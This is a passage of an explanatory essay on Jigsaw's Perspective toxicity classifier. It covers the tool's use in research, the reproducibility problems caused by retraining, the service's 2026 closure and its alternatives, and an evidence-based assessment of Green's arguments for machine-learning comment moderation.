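|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity or hate-speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 |

So in 140 of the papers, Perspective was a tool for producing other results. This breakdown is less certain than the total because one researcher sorted the papers by hand, and a language model used as a check gave the same type of use for only 80% of them, although the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

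Perspective was free, fast and easy to use, which made it attractive to researchers studying millions of posts. But Jigsaw retrained its models without giving researchers a way to keep using an earlier version. It announced updates in an online group, but said it could not announce every change. Retraining helped moderators, who needed the models to keep up with new slurs, but it meant that researchers could get a different score for the same text a year later.

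A 2023 study by Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, measured how large the effect could be. The researchers ran the same RealToxicityPrompts sentences through a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the new model.

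### The closure and the alternatives

Jigsaw announced in January 2026 that it would close Perspective. The service will remain active until December 31, 2026, but in February Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas. Jigsaw said in its closure notice that advances in AI had left "less demand for a standalone tool" and that its own mission was moving on to new challenges. It offered no direct help with migration and referred users to "various tools" inspired by Perspective, without naming any.

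The first reason is plausible, though Jigsaw published no usage figures with the notice to support it. A general language model can now judge comments against a site's own rules, which Perspective never allowed. Before news of the closure reached a discussion on Discourse's support forum, someone there had reported that customers were using language models through the Discourse AI plugin because they could adapt them to each community. But one user found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community, and was advised to try a newer version.

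The closure is harder on researchers, who will no longer be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have tried to limit the damage by scoring 77 public datasets between May and August 2026. Their archive holds scores and record identifiers for 5.9 million pieces of text, including the Detox comments and RealToxicityPrompts, but researchers have to get the texts themselves from the original datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers with these scores, but they can't use the archive to score new text or recover what earlier versions of Perspective would have returned. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions it gave annotators.

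They also reviewed the main alternatives. Detoxify is an open classifier that anyone can keep running, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, which would leave researchers with the same problem they had with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy along with the text. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of either, but those who write different policies will measure different things, so they need to publish the policy as well as the model's version. For a publisher, being able to write the policy is mostly an advantage, since the publisher can test each draft on comments its moderators have already approved or rejected.

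## Green's case for machine learning in moderation, tested

Green made her fullest public case for Perspective in a 2018 TED talk. She argued that abuse drives people out of online conversations and leads websites to close those conversations. A model can learn to recognise abusive comments, and software can check far more comments than moderators can. The software could also show people how a comment might come across before they posted it, which Green hoped would produce "empathy at scale". She acknowledged that machine learning "still makes plenty of mistakes", but thought the possible gains made it worth pursuing.

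### Does abuse silence people?

Green asked her audience to imagine a woman who posts on social media, gets a reply saying that she will be raped while her son watches, and has her home address published online. Would she carry on posting? Green said that when harassment goes unchecked, "free speech is stifled".

Surveys suggest that many people hold back from posting, including some who have only seen others attacked. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of American adults said that witnessing harassment had led them not to post something, and 13% had stopped using an online service. Among women aged 18 to 29, 45% had held back. People counted as holding back even if they had withheld only one comment, so the figures don't show how much speech was lost.

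People who speak in public for work or activism report more self-censorship. According to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), 41% of the women surveyed censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% did so in their work. The respondents were journalists, activists and other public communicators, so they resemble the woman in Green's example but are not typical of women in general.

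Wikipedia's edit history shows what people do after receiving abuse. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments on user talk pages in six languages. They treated a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six Perspective attributes. They compared how many days the recipient edited Wikipedia in the 100 days before and the 100 days after the comment, and subtracted the change among similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic one.

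On the English Wikipedia, editors lost an average of 1.2 active days after receiving a toxic comment. In the other editions, the average loss ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French. These averages are small, but they combine editors who carried on as before with others who never came back, and editors in all six languages were more likely to leave for good after a toxic comment. The study was observational, however. Editors who are insulted have often just made an edit that someone else dislikes, and losing that dispute could be part of why they leave.

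The main experimental evidence seems to point the other way. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and the researchers did not tell the group when this started. The extension used the open classifier Detoxify with a low threshold of 0.3, and hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies the group would have seen. The group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9% fall) and 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, such as Reddit.

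Hartmann and colleagues cite this result against Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which assumes that toxic comments make people leave. The objection to the definition is fair, but it doesn't refute Green, because the experiment measured how long people used a website, and someone can be fascinated by an ugly argument but never want to join in. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those shown more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments. They also found some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that they could be drawn to such posts without enjoying them.

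In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) used Perspective to score about 500 million comments from eight platforms, going back to Usenet discussions of the late 1980s. Fewer different people took part as a conversation went on, but the decline was almost the same in toxic and non-toxic conversations. This is good evidence that toxicity doesn't usually end a discussion. It is weaker evidence about whether toxicity silences people, because the data don't include anyone who was put off before commenting, and someone who enjoys a fight can replace someone who leaves.

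A smaller study included people who never posted. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss politics for four weeks. Those who never posted were more likely than the others to find the discussions toxic and disrespectful. But among those who did post, people who found the discussions toxic wrote more. These are correlations, but they would explain how abuse can silence some people without reducing the total number of comments, which makes the loss easy to miss. Green was probably right that abuse drives people out.

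The browser experiment points to a different difficulty for Green's case, because hiding toxic content reduced the number of advertisements people saw on Facebook by 27%. A newspaper that wants a civil comment section has reason to use a tool like Perspective, but a platform that makes money from attention could lose some of it by using the tool well. In her talk, Green treated abuse as a problem that hosts wanted to solve but could not, which fits the New York Times better than Facebook.

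### Can a model learn how words land?

Green said that Jigsaw wanted to build models that could "understand the emotional impact of language". She illustrated this with two messages someone could have sent her before the talk, "Break a leg at TED!" and "I'll break your legs at TED." A person sees at once that the first wishes her luck and the second threatens her, although the words are nearly the same. She said a model has to be trained to tell them apart.

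The example shows why a list of banned words is not enough. "Break" appears in both messages and is harmless in most sentences, so software has to learn from combinations such as "I'll break your". A classifier trained on enough threats and good wishes could do that. But this is a fairly easy case, because the text contains everything needed to tell the two messages apart. A harder case is "I'll break your legs", which Perspective would score the same whether it came from a stranger or from a friend before a football match.

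CJ Adams of Jigsaw gave a similar example in Community Signal's podcast interview *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*. Sports fans like to talk about crushing and killing the other team, and the toxicity model could mistake this for threats. He suggested that these communities combine Perspective's narrower scores, such as those for threats and sexually explicit language, in proportions that suited them. This would help a sports forum that wanted to ignore threatening language, but not one that wanted to allow jokes about the other team and still catch real threats to its members.

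"Emotional impact" also overstates what the model learned. At best, it could predict how a group of strangers thought a comment would be received. The crowd-workers who labelled its training comments were not the people the comments were aimed at, and the labels did not record whether anyone had left the discussion.

People in the same discussion can come away with very different impressions of it. In the Reddit study, Oswald and colleagues used Perspective to measure each community's average toxicity, which correlated only weakly (0.15) with how toxic members felt their community was. This result illustrates the variation, but it is not a proper test of Perspective, since there were just six communities and little toxicity in any of them.

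Green herself described the identity-term error discussed earlier. She told Khosla (2020), in *Can Jigsaw Solve the Internet's Propaganda Puzzle?*, that Perspective had accepted "Yasmin is a researcher" but flagged the sentence as possibly toxic if it called her a feminist or Muslim researcher. She said that Jigsaw had corrected the error with neutral sentences from news articles, although Jigsaw's 2018 paper describes using Wikipedia. Nobody who understood the emotional impact of "Muslim researcher" would need that correction. The model had learned which words tend to accompany abuse, which is often useful for finding abuse but is not the same as understanding it.

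### Scale and human judgement

Green said in the TED talk that the advantage of such a model is that it can "scale to the size of the online toxicity phenomenon". Her example was the Times, which she said had tripled its share of articles open to comments. The independent count described earlier found a smaller increase, but it supports her main point that a newspaper could open many more discussions without hiring many more moderators.

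In MIT Technology Review's *Terrible people have learned to exploit the internet* (2018), Green described machine learning as a way to "help moderators and communities" deal with toxicity, not as a replacement for people. Adams likewise called it an assistant that could help moderators work faster.

Handling more comments is in tension with leaving the decisions to people. If a moderator still reads every comment, sorting them by score saves some effort but doesn't let the moderator handle many more. Most of the gain comes from comments nobody reads. When Times moderators approved comments in batches, they were choosing a threshold more than judging individual comments.

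This trade seems reasonable for approving comments that are very likely to be harmless, since the worst likely result is that an insult stays on the website until someone reports it. The trade is harder to justify for rejections and bans, for which Perspective was equally available, because the person affected may have done nothing wrong and the error may never be discovered.

### Feedback and "empathy at scale"

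Green thought Perspective could do more than make moderators more efficient. People talking face to face can see how their words are received, and she asked her audience to imagine software giving commenters similar feedback as they typed. Adams made the same comparison in his interview. He said that if you shout at someone, they lean back and open their eyes wide, and he wanted to bring "a little bit of that humanity" to the comment box.

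Jigsaw and the newspaper publisher McClatchy tested giving people feedback when their comments seemed toxic. In a six-week trial on one McClatchy website, 36% of the people who got feedback edited their comment to make it less toxic. In a 12-week trial on another site, 40% did so. On both sites, about 20% gave up on the comment and about 40% posted a toxic comment anyway.

A larger trial with OpenWeb covered more than 400,000 comments by about 50,000 people on websites including AOL, Newsweek, RT and Salon. Of those who received feedback, 34% edited their comments, and 54% of the edited comments met the site's standards, so only about 18% of the warnings led to an acceptable revision. That is still useful, since a warning takes almost no effort to issue and each acceptable revision saves a moderator from rejecting a comment.

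Most of these people would presumably have posted their first version without the warning, so it is fair to credit the warning with the edits. But the companies involved ran the trials themselves, and someone who edits a comment might have thought again about the person they are answering or might have just replaced a swear word with an insult that the software misses.

Twitter tested a similar prompt in a randomised experiment published in 2022. Users who saw it when they were about to post something offensive posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and the tweets that had triggered the prompt drew fewer offensive replies. The experiment is better evidence than the edit rates because it compares what two similar groups posted. The effect is also much smaller than one might expect if a third of people edit their comments.

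It isn't clear how much of the benefit depends on machine learning. Patrick O'Keefe, who interviewed Adams, had long used a list of banned words on his own forum. Anyone who used one was shown the word and could edit the post before it appeared. He roughly estimated that this reduced the number of posts moderators removed for profanity by more than 90%. A word list could not catch a politely worded threat, and a small forum's members may be unusually willing to cooperate. Still, Adams agreed that people paid too much attention to the quality of the model and too little to the experience of using it. He said that showing commenters the word "toxicity" worked badly, and that it was better to ask them to reread the community's guidelines.

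General reminders have worked less well than prompts about a particular comment. Two of the six communities in the Reddit study received reminders to stay civil and respectful, and Oswald and colleagues found no reduction in toxicity, though there was little toxicity to begin with. In another experiment, people saw a message about social norms when they entered a simulated news feed, and it did not significantly change how they engaged with harmful posts.

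None of these trials measured empathy. The closest test is in *Taming toxic talk*, by Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. They invited people whose comments had been removed as highly toxic to talk to a chatbot about it, and 893 took part, including a control group that did not have the conversation. Depending on the group, the chatbot told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged people to reflect on their behaviour. In a sample of 150 conversations, 21% of participants showed some self-reflection, and some expressed remorse. But Foote and colleagues found no significant difference in toxic behaviour over the following month between those who had talked to a chatbot and those who had not.

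This intervention differed from Green's because it came after people had commented, not while they were writing. But it did much more than a warning to encourage people to consider others, and it reached people who were willing to talk. If it did not measurably change their behaviour, a brief prompt is unlikely to make people lastingly more empathetic. The prompts still have some value, since they do seem to improve some comments.

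The idea that civility spreads has better support. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic content from users, the average toxicity of what those users wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The researchers did not ask users to reconsider anything, which suggests that ordinary moderation may do more for the tone of a conversation than feedback to the person writing.

### Who decides what is toxic?

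Green treated Perspective's errors as problems to solve. Asked in 2018 whether biased algorithms could harm some groups, she said her team was spending a lot of time preventing this, because bias would undermine the aim of "inclusive and empathetic conversations". Jigsaw did reduce some of the bias, as described earlier. But even with more accurate labels, Jigsaw would still have to choose whose idea of toxicity the model should learn.

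Hartmann and colleagues, building on Rieder and Skop's work, object that Jigsaw controlled both the definition of toxicity and the tool that applied it. Jigsaw gave each attribute a one-sentence definition and did not explain how the attributes related to toxicity or whether the list was complete. Outsiders could measure the results but not examine most of the choices behind them.

Adams explained one of those choices, which was to ask annotators about toxicity rather than offensiveness. He said that annotators asked whether a comment is offensive may object to its topic or opinion, whereas they tend to agree about toxicity because it concerns how something is said. He called the term "somewhat nebulous" and thought this helped. Agreement among annotators is a good practical reason for the choice, since consistent labels make a better classifier, but it does not show that a given community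 would want to moderate by that standard.

Green responded to differences between communities by dividing toxicity into parts. In MIT Technology Review's *The Woman Battling Hate Speech, Censorship, and Extremism Online (and Off)* (2017), she listed obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and said that "different communities online may care about one and not the other". Publishers had a separate score for each and chose their own thresholds, so they kept the final say over what appeared on their websites.

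A publisher could decide how much weight to give insults, but not what counted as an insult. Adams described a "long term dream" in which a community could upload examples of what it considered toxic and get back its own model, but said this did not yet exist. The Times had something close to this, because Jigsaw had trained a model on its moderators' decisions. A small forum has no such archive, so it had to accept Jigsaw's categories or not use Perspective.

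Every moderator applies somebody's standard, so it would be unfair to expect a neutral definition of toxicity. The problem with Perspective was that one company's standard reached so many websites, often through comment software that the publisher had not designed. The right answer was to give communities more choice, which Green had identified by 2017, but Jigsaw only partly delivered it.

### From finding bad comments to promoting good ones

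In 2024 Jigsaw added experimental scores to Perspective for qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. A website could use them to move thoughtful comments to the top of a discussion instead of only looking for comments to remove. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, a later account of the project, describes Perspective as a tool for finding comments that "discourage or foster participation". The original definition of toxicity covered only comments that discourage participation.

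Showing better comments first fits the evidence on participation fairly well. If people stay silent because a discussion looks hostile, this change could encourage them to join in without removing anyone's comment. Mistakes also do less harm, because a good comment with a low score only appears further down the page. But when there are hundreds of comments, a low position can hide one almost as effectively as removal, and somebody still has to define compassion or good reasoning for the annotators.

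Green has since moved further from moderation. In an interview for TechStuff's *The Story*, she discussed What Could BG Be?, a project for which her team went to Bowling Green, Kentucky, to work out how AI could improve the town hall. In 2018 she already wanted to make conversation possible between people with different politics and values. The Kentucky project starts by asking residents to contribute, whereas Perspective started with comments that might drive people away.
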